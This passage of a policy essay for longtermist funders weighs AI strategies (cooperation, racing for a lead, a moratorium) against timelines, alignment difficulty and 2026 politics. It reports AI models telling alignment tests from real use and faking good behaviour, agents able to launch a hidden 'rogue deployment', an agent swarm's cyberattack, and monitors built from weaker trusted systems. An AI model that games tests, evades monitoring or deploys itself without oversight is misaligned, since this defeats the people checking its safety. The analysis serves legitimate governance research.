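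Some longtermists, including MacAskill, reply that we should treat the unknown effects as balancing out because we don't know whether they are good or bad overall. DiGiovanni answers that not knowing this is different from having reason to think that they balance. Discovering a new way that slowing AI could backfire may be evidence that there are others, and the assumption of balance then no longer holds. He adds that people don't discover considerations at random, since they may notice more of those that favour their own plans. The assumption of balance works well for chance effects, such as which children people conceive, but it doesn't settle questions about the speed of AI progress, where there are specific reasons on each side.

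Another reply is that people have to act anyway, so they should go with their best guess. Greaves points out that governments deciding on wars or taxes, and people deciding whether to have children, also face strong reasons on both sides with no agreed way to weigh them. Most of them use their judgement and decide. DiGiovanni answers that judgement deserves trust when people understand how their actions work and have often succeeded at something similar, and that attempts to improve the far future meet neither condition.

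AI governance is somewhere in between. Officials can find out whether a register tracks chips, and companies can find out whether thieves break in. Nobody will get similar feedback on whether a longer American lead made the next million years better. Best guesses are therefore more trustworthy for the early steps in an argument than for the last one. This favours goals whose benefits don't depend on a long chain of disputed steps. A best guess about the last step is still usable, but a small difference between two such guesses is a poor reason to rank one goal above another.

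Robust goals reduce the number of disputed steps, but people can check a goal only against futures they have thought of. Pursuing a good goal can also do harm. DiGiovanni distinguishes a change that would be good if it happened from an effort that reliably brings it about without serious side effects. For example, better company security might be good in almost every future, but a campaign for it might give companies an excuse to shut out the auditors who look for secret loyalties. Testing a goal against many scenarios doesn't test the campaign for it, so a funder has to examine both.

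The remaining reply is to gather information or save money until the questions are clearer. DiGiovanni mentions that people might be able to justify this without arbitrary guesses. It works best for uncertainties that evidence can reduce, such as how hard alignment is, and much less well for questions about the far future. Muehlhauser warned in 2021 that several people, including himself, had tried to find out which goals were worth pursuing, and that it wasn't clear they had made much progress.

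Waiting is also a choice with uncertain effects. Ord reports Kokotajlo's forecast of a 28% chance that transformative AI arrives by January 2029. If it does, a funder who is still saving then will have missed the chance to prepare. Someone who can't say whether slowing AI would do good or harm has no better grounds for calling inaction harmless.

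## How alignment difficulty and time change the ranking

Evidence can reduce some of this uncertainty. The ranking of goals depends most on how hard alignment is and how soon transformative AI arrives. In the worked example, the funder's view of alignment difficulty determined whether halting ranked above company security. A goal that takes a long time to achieve is worth little if transformative AI arrives first.

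### A map of three strategies

In late 2024, Convergence Analysis compared three strategies using a heat map that showed which it would favour at each combination of alignment difficulty and time. Under cooperative development, many developers build AI under shared rules and develop protective technology first. Under strategic advantage, the United States and its allies take control of their AI companies, formally or in practice, and race for a lead. A global moratorium slows or stops frontier development everywhere.

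On the map, alignment difficulty ranges from the case where today's methods would keep even a superintelligence aligned to the case where any system built with deep learning would start seeking power once it became superhuman. The time until AI could replace a remote worker at any economically or scientifically relevant task ranges from about three years to more than 30. The table gives a rough summary.

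| Alignment | Under 5 years | 5 to 20 years | Over 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Strategic advantage, or a moratorium if only two or three years remain | Cooperative development | Cooperative development |
| Moderate | Strategic advantage or a moratorium | Cooperative development with stronger safeguards, or strategic advantage | Cooperative development |
| Very hard | Moratorium | Moratorium | Cooperative development |

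Cooperation needs time because a whole society has to adopt protective technology, while an attacker needs only one working tool. Convergence Analysis also expects that when time is very short, the temptation to race or cheat will be too strong for shared rules to hold.

If alignment is moderately difficult, it is harder to regulate, because AI systems might fake good behaviour and a company could pass every required test with a dangerous model. A single government project wouldn't have to enforce alignment through rules, and could spend as much on alignment research as it liked. But it would also be in a race, and Convergence Analysis admits that the harder alignment was, the greater the pressure to cut safety work would be. If alignment is very hard, it doesn't matter who builds superintelligence, and only a moratorium helps.

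The most surprising result is in the bottom right of the table, where Convergence Analysis prefers cooperation because decades of research might bring a breakthrough and people would enjoy the benefits of AI in the meantime. Barnett and Scher would probably answer that decades of research help only if nobody builds superintelligence before the breakthrough.

The map also treats time as fixed, although each strategy would change it. A moratorium that held could lengthen a five-year wait to thirty years, and a race would shorten the wait. Convergence Analysis makes part of this point when it warns that racing too early speeds up AI without securing a lead any sooner. A short wait is therefore a reason to consider a halt, but a long wait may only be possible because somebody has already slowed AI development.

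### What the map assumes

Convergence Analysis assumes that the reader starts out indifferent between the three strategies. It calls this assumption unrealistic and makes it only to isolate the effects of difficulty and time. Someone who thinks a race would cause a war can therefore still oppose strategic advantage where the map favours it, though less strongly than elsewhere.

It also assumes all three strategies are feasible. China might negotiate in good faith, strong evidence of danger could persuade governments to slow down together, and regulators could require meaningful tests. Convergence Analysis thinks a moratorium would be the hardest to bring about and cooperative development the easiest, but it leaves this out of the map.

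That makes the map a poor guide to individual grants, because the strategy that would do the most good may also be the one a grant is least likely to bring about.

### Which switches stay open

Governments can change strategy later, but some changes are easier than others. From cooperative development, they can gradually tighten the rules until they amount to a moratorium, or take over the companies they already regulate. Abandoning the pursuit of strategic advantage is much harder, since arms races are difficult to wind down. Countries could move from a moratorium to cooperative development, and some proposals for a halt include this step, but accumulated chips might make the change abrupt. Convergence Analysis thinks switching from a moratorium to pursuing strategic advantage is infeasible.

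The flexibility of cooperation is a good reason to begin with it when nobody knows how hard alignment is. But that flexibility only helps if someone notices that alignment is hard while it's still possible to stop. Governments would have several chances to notice and react in twenty years, but if they had only three, they might spend the whole time passing the first set of rules. Flexibility is worth least when time is short, which is also when Convergence Analysis thinks cooperation would break down.

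Cooperation can also turn into a race without anyone choosing to race. If all the leading projects are in one country and its government ends up controlling what they build, other countries will see this as a bid for strategic advantage.

### Evidence on time

The best evidence on the current pace of AI progress comes from METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates AI models. It examined Anthropic's internal data from mid-August to late October 2026, including benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on computing use and staff surveys, and interviewed about 15 key employees. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's main finding that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. METR was confident that faster growth in computing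 power wasn't the cause, and guessed that about 80% of the speed-up came from using AI in the research.

Suppose someone expected transformative AI in ten years at the old pace. It would take five years at twice that pace, nearly eight at 1.3 times, and a little over three at three times. METR's central estimate would therefore move this person from the middle of the table to the edge of the left-hand column. If alignment is easy or moderately hard, this shift weakens the case for cooperation and strengthens the case for a lead or a moratorium. If alignment is very hard, the ranking doesn't change, because a moratorium already came first.

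The pace might also keep rising. METR saw no significant obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months, but it wasn't confident and changed its mind about the obstacles several times during the review. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that a naive extrapolation leaves less than a year before full recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI systems build better AI systems with little human help.

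The doubling is open to doubt because the benchmarks cover tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate the improvement, and because progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. Outsiders also can't check much of METR's reasoning, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defends the removal, saying that explaining the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster.

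AI can speed up researchers without being able to replace them. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI of whether models could replace researchers. Models had to invent a training technique as good as one that human researchers had recently published but the models had never seen. The best attempt achieved 15% of the human technique's gain, even though the experiments used thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. The test covered only one technique, so the result might differ for others.

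AI agents also failed when a team based at Princeton gave them the research questions behind two unpublished papers, six days and thousands of dollars. The original papers' authors reviewed the agents' papers and rejected both. According to *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, the agents had some impressive ideas but dropped them after trying them on poor data. They gave up their most ambitious aims within a day and left more than half of their budget for AI use unspent. The reviewers knew that AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach, but neither would explain the unspent budget.

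Agents do better on shorter tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October they succeeded on 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success rates ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models.

The tasks that agents can't do limit the speed-up. If AI did half of all research work instantly and the other half still went at human speed, research would go twice as fast. Going ten times as fast would require AI to do nine-tenths of the work. Further acceleration therefore depends on judgement that the agents lacked, such as knowing which idea to keep working on. Agents may acquire that judgement soon. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI is aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

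Someone who gives weight to all of this should probably expect transformative AI sooner than they did a year ago, while allowing for a long wait in case agents are slow to develop research judgement. This shift lowers the value of goals that take ten years to achieve, but it changes the preferred strategy only for people who were already near one of the map's boundaries.

### Evidence on alignment difficulty

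Test results are a weak guide to how hard alignment is, and they're getting weaker. For METR's *Notes*, researchers had AI agents examine 19 alignment tests and 36 capability tests. They found that recent models are increasingly able to tell the two apart, often because the setting looks fake or the task looks like a trap.

The funder in the worked example put the chance that alignment is hard at 30%. Suppose, as a rough illustration, that a model would pass its alignment tests 90% of the time if alignment were not hard and 30% of the time if it were. A pass would then lower the funder's estimate to 12.5%, which is low enough for the halting grant to do slight harm on average. But if a misaligned model could recognise the tests, raising the 30% pass rate to 80%, a pass would lower the estimate only to about 28%, and the ranking would not change.

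METR has also studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its *Progress Report* (2026) says that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had both the ability and the motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without humans knowing. This counts against the easiest alignment scenarios, in which AI systems never become power-seeking by accident.

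The funder would need evidence about three times as likely to appear if alignment is hard as if it isn't to rank the halting grant above the security grant. METR's finding is probably weaker than that, because a minimal rogue deployment falls far short of a takeover, and careless training might produce the motive even if careful training would remove it. If the finding were twice as likely when alignment is hard, the funder's probability that alignment is hard would rise from 30% to 46%, and the security grant would still rank first.

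There is also evidence that alignment may be easier than this suggests. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) points out that today's models learn from human writing, so they come to understand human values well before developers start shaping their behaviour. A system trained only to win strategy games would be much harder to align.

These results do little to show whether alignment is moderately or extremely difficult, the question that matters most for choosing between a lead and a moratorium. Agents that could start a rogue deployment might only need better monitoring, or they might be an early example of a problem that nobody can solve in time. OpenAI says it doesn't know how to reach full recursive self-improvement safely, but that is compatible with either level of difficulty.

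The two cruxes are also linked. Many plans for controlling a powerful AI system use weaker, trusted systems to watch it, and these plans work less well if each system is far more capable than the one before. If AI research is automated soon, Forethought expects faster progress afterwards. It recognises that early systems would probably resemble today's fairly tame models, but still thinks the risk of takeover is higher if time is short. Evidence that AI will arrive sooner should therefore also make people somewhat more pessimistic about alignment.

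### Whether short timelines deserve extra weight

Many people who work on AI risk argue that scenarios where transformative AI arrives early can deserve most of someone's effort, even if they are unlikely. Fewer people would have had time to work on the problem, and the risk of takeover would be higher, so each person's work would do more good. Forethought uses the term "leverage" for the expected impact of a strategy in a given scenario.

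Suppose a funder sees a 20% chance that transformative AI arrives within three years, a 40% chance that it takes three to ten years and a 40% chance that it takes longer. The funder thinks a dollar does three times as much good in the earliest scenario as in the middle one, and a third as much in the latest. If the funder divided its attention by multiplying each scenario's probability by the good a dollar does in it, the earliest scenario would get 53% despite being the least likely, the middle one 35% and the latest 12%.

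One commenter on Ord's essay about timelines added that work aimed at an early arrival is usually still useful if AI takes longer, while work aimed at a late arrival is less likely to be useful if AI comes early. A team that learns to monitor today's models can go on to monitor later ones. But work that pays off slowly can't always be postponed. Forethought's examples include helping candidates for junior political office and building up AI safety research in China.

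Forethought agrees that early scenarios are more neglected and riskier, but argues that priorities should also depend on how good the future would be if the work succeeded, because preventing a takeover is worth more if humanity would then do well. Two of its researchers each estimated the value of that future for three dates at which AI might fully automate AI research.

| Full automation of AI research by the end of | First researcher's estimate | Second researcher's estimate |
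|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 0.21 | 0.044 |
| 2035 | 0.27 | 0.068 |
| 2045 | 0.14 | 0.043 |

The figures are estimates of the value of a future without AI takeover, where a near-best future is worth 1. The 2027 estimates are lower than the 2035 estimates mainly because a very fast transition makes it easier for a few people to seize power. The 2045 estimates are also lower than those for 2035, mainly because the researchers expect authoritarian governments, above all China's, to have more influence by then.

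On these estimates, a future saved in 2035 is worth about 30% to 50% more than one saved in 2027. If a project would cut the risk of takeover three times as much in the earlier scenario, it would still do about twice as much good there. Forethought's objection therefore reduces the extra weight on early arrival, but doesn't remove it, if the case for threefold leverage is strong. It could reverse the conclusion if the case for favouring early arrival was only slight.

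Later scenarios would probably also have more resources available. Forethought says the effective altruism community has grown by 10% to 25% a year. At those rates, its resources would multiply by between two and six from 2027 to 2035. Money is also hard to spend well quickly, because new organisations need time to hire and train people. Forethought therefore suggests that experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately should focus on early scenarios, and that funders trying to prevent a takeover should focus on scenarios closer to 2035.

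The value of work on the quality of the future depends on humanity avoiding a takeover. Forethought thinks humanity is more likely to avoid one if AI takes longer, so it tentatively recommends aiming this work at about 2045. A funder who follows this advice might pay for plans to halt AI if they could be ready within a few years, and expect research on the rights of AI systems to be useful much later.

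Forethought's researchers don't put much trust in their numbers, and say that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could easily have made 2027 look best. The estimates also depend heavily on how bad they think Chinese leadership would be, which other longtermists may dispute. Leverage has to include the value of what the work saves, and that point depends less on the particular estimates.

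The note dates from January 2026, before METR's assessment of Anthropic. Faster research makes the earliest scenario more likely without changing the leverage of each scenario, so it strengthens the case for work that produces results soon.

### What would settle the cruxes

The most useful test of how much time is left would be to repeat Epoch AI's experiment with several new techniques. These would have to be unpublished or very recent, because a model could copy any technique described in its training data. If agents regularly matched the human gains, the main reason to doubt a rapid acceleration would be gone. If several more generations of models stayed near 15%, full automation of AI research would look much further away.

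METR could also repeat its measurement at Anthropic. If the pace had risen from twice the old pace to four times, without unusual growth in computing power, that would be strong evidence for a short wait. A fall back towards 1.3 times would suggest the recent burst was temporary.

It is easier to show that alignment is hard than that it is easy. If several companies found that their models hid an unintended aim from testers and kept it through training meant to remove it, that would be strong evidence that current methods don't work. Even many good results couldn't show as clearly that alignment is easy, because the systems that matter most will be more capable than any that people have tested.

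Good test results could still become more informative than they are today. Researchers could train models to have particular aims and conceal them, then ask auditors to find those aims without telling them what to look for. If the auditors nearly always succeeded, a clean audit of an ordinary model would be reassuring. Testers would also need tests that models can't recognise as tests.

Some of the evidence already exists, but only companies and a few outsiders can see it. METR (2026) reviewed an unredacted version of Anthropic's report on the risk that its model Claude Opus 4.6 would sabotage people's work. OpenAI thinks the law should require AI companies to publish signs of progress towards recursive self-improvement. If publishing this information would speed up competitors, companies could report it confidentially to a government agency, as Winter and Bullock propose.

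## What is politically achievable

Convergence Analysis left political feasibility out of its map, but the chance that governments will adopt a strategy can change within weeks. A funder's choice depends on how much one more grant would raise that chance. Funding a treaty may be a better use of money than funding a transparency law that will pass anyway, if the grant raises the treaty's chance from 1% to 1.1%.

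### Whether a halt is out of reach

In April 2026, Winter and Bullock wrote that a treaty prohibiting frontier AI development, or a moratorium on building data centres, had "no realistic chance of becoming law in the near future" in the United States or Europe, but that California, New York and the EU already had transparency requirements. Those requirements are good evidence that modest measures can pass, but weaker evidence about ambitious ones, because legislators passed the requirements before AI became a major election issue.

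Advocates of a halt, such as ControlAI, think they can change what is politically feasible. They expect political will for a halt to grow as people see what AI can do.

Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy adviser, now runs AVERI, an organisation that promotes independent audits of AI companies. In late 2024 he called for comprehensive American regulation by the end of 2025. Early in 2026, in *We're in Triage Mode for AI Policy*, he argued that the country had lost too much time to get AI policy fully right. He thought it could at best remove 80% of the risk with 20% of the effort that would have been possible if the technology had moved more slowly and the country had started earlier.

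Brundage would focus on the worst outcomes, such as a biological weapon that kills billions, an AI takeover or a stable global dictatorship. He accepts that governments will probably fail to prevent some lesser disasters, including an unjust economic transition and terrorist attacks that kill thousands or even millions. He would also focus on the top few dozen AI companies, or fewer, because there aren't enough qualified auditors to examine hundreds.

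Longtermists would mostly choose the same outcomes, since these could be permanent. The short list of companies is harder to defend because, as Brundage himself agrees, the 70th most capable company may be able to cause serious harm within a year or so. Auditing the leaders would then delay such harm only briefly, and protection against the other companies would have to come from defences such as vaccines ordered in advance, which he lists among the opportunities governments missed in 2025.

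Brundage also criticises insiders who say that Congress is broken or that nothing happens in an election year, because saying so helps make it true. He wanted a federal compromise before the November 2026 elections, but Congress didn't pass one. The insiders had predicted this, but Brundage would also expect it if enough people believed them.

### State laws and company support

The state laws fit Winter and Bullock's forecast best. California's SB 53 makes frontier developers publish a safety policy, and New York's RAISE Act will require a detailed one from 2027. Brundage says that industry lobbying weakened both. A company can satisfy SB 53 with a bad policy, and neither law requires an outside check that the company follows its policy. Illinois partly closed this gap in July with SB 315, the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to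 the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The audits start in 2028, which may be too late if transformative AI arrives before the end of the decade.

Anthropic supported all three laws. Amodei explains that the company favoured transparency first because rules written in advance could miss the most important risks, and disclosures would provide evidence for more precise rules later. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) endorsed four more California bills on OpenAI's behalf, including some that the company had not supported until a recent jump in AI capabilities made it reconsider. He also asked for shared standards on when developers should slow down or stop.

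This only partly supports the claim that feasibility changes as AI improves. Calling for standards places little burden on a company until someone writes them. OpenAI also wants mandatory safety rules to cover only a few well-resourced laboratories.

The state laws and the companies' support made audits and incident reports easier to achieve, but helped the case for a halt only indirectly, by improving the evidence of danger. They may also have reduced how much a funder can add. When the largest developers already back a transparency law, another grant to promote it achieves little, although a grant to stop lobbyists from weakening it might achieve a lot.

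### Washington and Beijing

The Trump administration began by dismissing fears about AI. Vice President JD Vance said in Paris in February 2025 that nobody would win the AI future "by hand-wringing about safety" (Platformer, *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*). On 14 September 2026, Trump called the idea of AI taking over the world a "HOAX" and said that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president (ABC News, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'*, 2026). Ten days later, before a summit with Xi Jinping in Washington, he expected no agreement on guardrails and wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" (Political Wire, *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails*, 2026).

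The summit nevertheless produced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a communication channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes written statements from both governments confirming the two agreements. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) notes that neither side has made clear which incidents would justify using the channel. In CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, Trump says the United States is "not going to be putting on brakes" and leads China by at least a year.

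By 9 November, Trump was saying "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they didn't leave the US far behind China (Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026)). On 19 November, at a summit of Pacific countries in Shenzhen, he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" (News' *US opposes ‘globalist regulation’ of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China* (2026)). Bloomberg quotes him as saying "robust regulation" instead, which would rule out strong domestic laws as well as international ones. The next day he announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" because the technology "may be too super". He gave no details of the guardrails or of when the two countries would negotiate them (KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026)).

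The most specific result of the Shenzhen talks is an agreement between Trump and Xi that no major military operation should start without a human being involved, according to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that the agreement appears in no written statement from the talks. Bessent added that it had nothing to do with competition, and that American companies needed to keep their lead.

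These talks made limited shared rules more likely, especially rules against letting machines start a war. They should also help advocates of deterrence by sabotage, because Hendrycks and colleagues want rivals to tell each other in advance how they would escalate. The talks did little to make a halt more likely. Trump's language changed a great deal in ten weeks, but neither government agreed to limit AI development. Because Trump opposed regulation one day and promised guardrails the next, a funder shouldn't revise an estimate of what is achievable much after any single remark.

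American chip policy moved towards a longer lead in the same week. The Straits Times reports that on 16 November the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those in overseas data centres that rent computing power to Chinese companies. The two leaders still reached their agreement on military AI days later, so export controls and limited cooperation can coexist, at least for now.

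The limits could still make a halt harder in the long run. Bessent said that China was ordering few of the Nvidia chips it can still buy because it is trying to build its own. He thinks it is probably many years behind. If China had its own supply of advanced chips, it would have less to fear from a coalition that controlled everyone else's, and a halt would depend even more on persuading China to join.

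### The midterm elections

On 3 November, American voters approved bans or restrictions on data centres in at least 38 jurisdictions, according to Newsroom America's *Democrats Win AI Mandate in Midterms* (2026), which summarises an article by the journalist Casey Newton. In Texas, Gina Hinojosa won the governorship after campaigning for an immediate moratorium on new data centres. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Hashim, 2026) quotes a Goldman Sachs warning that short-term moratoriums could affect about 45% of planned additions to US data-centre capacity.

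Less than seven months earlier, Winter and Bullock had written that a moratorium had no realistic chance. Their forecast still looks right for a national law. In The National's *Will Democrats stop Trump's 'flourishing' AI and data centre policies?* (2026), one investment officer expects a federal moratorium to meet "an immediate veto". But the forecast was wrong about local governments, and state governments may follow them.

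In an August survey, 75% of Americans opposed building data centres in their communities (The New Republic's *Trump Tries to Push AI Conspiracy in Order to Protect His Agenda*), but much of the opposition concerns noise, pollution and electricity prices rather than superintelligence. Trump advised communities to "Make them pay", and a developer who offered cheaper electricity might win over many opponents without making AI any safer. Newton also warns that AI companies can build in other states or countries instead. Local bans therefore make an American lead harder to keep, but they help bring about a halt only if they lead to limits that companies can't escape by moving.

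The elections also gave Democrats both chambers of Congress. On the day after the election, Hashim thought they might hold as many as 56 Senate seats and 261 House seats. MeriTalk's *Democrats Eye Stronger AI Oversight in 120th Congress* reports an NBC News exit poll in which 65% of Democrats and 39% of Republicans called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. Hashim doubts that AI decided many votes outside some local contests, but he thinks the result makes strong AI legislation much more likely.

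With those numbers and no defections, Democrats would need four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes that most bills require. To override a veto, they would need 11 Republican senators and 29 Republican representatives. Winning over four Republican senators is plausible for a bill on testing and incident reports, but overriding a veto is very unlikely for Sanders and Casar's bill to pause frontier development, which would also divide Democrats.

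*Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* in National Law Review predicts that oversight will come first, since committees can hold hearings and demand documents without the president's signature. House Democrats have already asked five frontier companies to report safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours of detecting them. The article also argues that Congress is now much less likely to override state AI laws. Among the disputed goals, the elections probably did most for state laws and government access to information, and least for a longer American lead.

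### Whether public concern is enough

The events of 2026 partly support the view that political feasibility follows public concern. Voters' anger changed who controls Congress and what many towns allow, and members of Congress now call openly for a pause. Representative Yassamin Ansari wrote that it "can't wait until 2027". But concern can last for years without producing much law. Newton gives the example of social media, which alarmed Americans after the 2016 election. Congress never passed meaningful regulation, and judges and juries did most of the regulating instead.

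Accidents may change minds faster than campaigns. ABC News reports that in July a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents carried out a cyberattack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Amodei gave the attack as one reason to slow AI development, and worried that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm could take over the internet. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed that slowing down would be worthwhile. Trump called the warnings a hoax two days after Amodei's essay, so the attack affected executives' requests well before the president's statements.

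Nobody can separate the effects of campaigns, accidents and electricity bills on the politics of 2026. This matters to funders because they can pay for campaigns but can't control accidents. If accidents cause most of the political change, the best use of money may be to have good plans ready when one happens.

### Why present feasibility is a poor guide

Suppose a worldwide halt has almost no chance in ordinary times, however much funders spend, but there is a 20% chance of a crisis that makes governments consider a halt while it could still work. In such a crisis, they would agree to one 5% of the time without preparation, and 15% of the time if researchers had already developed reliable ways to check chips and data centres. Preparation then adds 0.2 × 10 = 2 percentage points to the chance of a halt. If it costs $20 million, each $1 million adds 0.1 points, the same as the halting grant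 in the worked example. A funder who considered only ordinary times would have estimated this benefit as close to zero.

A crisis would also change the value of a halt. If AI systems escaped control, for example, the funder might raise the chance that alignment is hard from 30% to 60%. A halt would then improve the chance of a good outcome by 0.6 × 20 − 0.4 × 3 = 10.8 percentage points on average. The preparation grant would be worth 0.001 × 0.108 = 0.000108 of the value at stake, slightly more than the security grant (0.0001). If the chance of a suitable crisis were only 5%, the preparation grant would be worth 0.000027, and the security grant would be worth nearly four times as much.

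These numbers are invented, and supporters of almost any unpopular goal could make up similar ones. So it helps to ask whether the preparation would take longer than the crisis. Lawyers could draft a treaty in weeks, and the limits in a draft written years earlier would probably be out of date. Nobody could develop and test equipment for monitoring data centres that quickly, so the case for funding this work before a crisis is much stronger.

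A crisis might also advance the wrong goal. If governments blamed a cyberattack on China, they might race harder. Winter and Bullock expect an unprepared government to regulate harshly or incompetently once the danger becomes obvious. Preparing for a halt therefore includes working out how to make it temporary and how to limit the powers used to enforce it.

### The atomic precedent

Plans for international control of atomic energy failed despite strong public concern. In March 1946, an American government committee proposed that an international authority control uranium and every plant that could make material for bombs. Bernard Baruch, the American representative, took a modified plan to the United Nations in June. He added punishments that no great power could veto, and said the United States would give up its bombs only once the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the United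 States to destroy its bombs first and refused to give up its veto. The talks deadlocked, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

The failure to agree on international control of atomic weapons after 1945 suggests that alarm alone does not make a treaty possible. Hiroshima had shown the danger, and the United States proposed a detailed plan within a year. But the United States and the Soviet Union disagreed about who should give up what first, and neither trusted the other to comply. An agreement to halt AI development between the United States as leader and China as it catches up could fail for the same reasons.

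The later history of nuclear arms control is more encouraging. American, British and Soviet negotiators discussed a ban on nuclear tests from 1958, but couldn't agree on inspections to detect underground explosions. In October 1962, the Cuban missile crisis brought the United States and the Soviet Union close to nuclear war. The following June they agreed to set up a hotline, and in August 1963 they signed a treaty with Britain that banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The final talks took less than two weeks, partly because the negotiators could draw on years of earlier work. The treaty left out underground tests, which were the hardest to detect from abroad. The crisis made the two sides more willing to reach an agreement, but the available ways of checking compliance limited what they could agree to.

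The comparison with AI fails in several ways. In 1946 everyone knew that the bomb worked, but people still disagree about whether superintelligence would escape control, and a catastrophe that settled the question might leave nobody to negotiate. Governments owned the bomb projects, whereas private companies build frontier AI, sell it to more than a billion people and lobby against limits on it. Many of the chips used to train it can also run everyday services, so inspectors would find a forbidden AI project harder to recognise than a bomb factory.

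Countries have a reason to agree to a treaty on AI that they didn't have with nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union could expect to be safer with its own bomb, but no country gains by building superintelligence first if nobody can control it. Leaders will act on this only if they believe the danger is real, and in September Trump was still calling it a hoax.

Time is the most worrying difference. Seventeen years passed between Baruch's plan and the partial test ban. Many people who want a halt expect superintelligence much sooner than that, so there may not be time for a second attempt if the first negotiations fail.

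## How a chosen goal shapes research

Talks on AI could stall if nobody has worked out beforehand how to check compliance, just as nuclear test-ban talks stalled over underground explosions. But compliance checks matter much more for some goals than for others. Someone who wants a treaty needs to know whether inspectors can tell that a data centre isn't training a forbidden model, while someone who wants to prevent a coup needs to know whether a leader could order AI systems to ignore the courts.

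### From a halt to research questions

Barnett and Scher list about 400 research questions and sort them by scenario. For the halt scenario, they work out what governments would need in order to stop dangerous AI development and keep it stopped. The table gives some examples.

| What a halt needs | Research question | What the answer affects |
|---|---|---|
| A limit on training | How much computing power does a dangerous model take, and how fast is that falling? | Which sites inspectors must watch |
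| A record of existing chips | How many chips could governments not find quickly? | How large a secret project could be |
| Checks on known chips | Can inspectors recognise forbidden work without seeing private data? | Whether people can keep using today's AI |
| A stable agreement | How long would a state that broke the agreement need to build a dangerous system? | How much warning other states would get |
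| A decision to halt | How many false alarms are acceptable? | Whether the halt comes in time |

People who wanted an American national project would ask how to measure the country's lead in AI, how to bring rival companies into one project and how to turn better AI into power over other states. Other goals raise some of the same questions. Barnett and Scher single out 18 questions as the most important, and they think forecasts of AI capabilities and computing needs would help in all four of their scenarios. A researcher who hasn't settled on a goal could start with those forecasts.

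Finding existing chips is probably the hardest part of enforcing a halt. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) divides enforcement into three tasks: stopping monitored chips from breaking the rules, bringing new chips into the monitored system, and finding chips that are already outside it. The paper reviews eight sets of proposals and finds that they focus mostly on monitored chips, which are the easiest to control because inspectors can always switch them off. New chips are also fairly easy to track while only a few companies can make them.

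Hidden chips are harder to detect in smaller facilities. Satellites can reliably spot a facility with about 10,000 H100s because it draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that looks out of place on a building that small. A facility with 1,000 can use the same kind of coolers as a hospital or hotel, and one with 100 fits in a 12-metre container.

Scher and colleagues' draft agreement limits unmonitored sites to 16 chips, but satellites can reliably find only facilities over 600 times that size. A hidden facility with 10,000 H100s, each doing roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, could exceed the draft's limit for a whole training run in little more than a day at full speed. Governments would have to look for smaller facilities by other means, such as sales records. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to their owners. Koopmanschap and Barten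 expect that further work would still leave around a million unaccounted for.

The draft's restrictions on research are even harder to check, because researchers can test many ideas on very few chips. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites a finding that about half of the innovations in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took less computing power to develop than eight H100 chips provide. Scher knows of no method that could find every cluster that small.

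Scher lists 28 other ways to check compliance or make violations less likely. For finding secret projects, the most useful are probably ordinary intelligence work and rewards for whistleblowers. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays informants 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid them more than $2 billion since 2010. Inspectors could also review the code for training runs on monitored chips. A secret project might still make a discovery on a small cluster, but it couldn't then use that discovery to train a powerful model in a large, known data centre.

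These tools also affect how disruptive a halt would be. Scher and colleagues think the technology for checking what chips are doing is so immature that an early agreement would need inspectors permanently on site, or chips switched off until better tools existed. One simple possibility is for inspectors to allow only slow cables between chips, since with 2025 methods, training a model requires much faster connections than running one. If this worked, people could keep using today's AI during a halt, and governments might be more willing to agree to one.

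### From preventing coups to research questions

Research on preventing coups starts with the people who might refuse to take part. In 2024, for example, several South Korean commanders refused orders during a constitutional crisis. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* suggests ways to keep the check that human refusal provides when AI systems do the work of soldiers and officials.

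One safeguard is government AI systems that obey the law. To build them, researchers would have to work out which laws a system must follow, how it should decide whether an action is probably illegal, and in which settings law-following should be required. Officials would stop using a system that refused requests too often, but one that refused too rarely would offer little protection.

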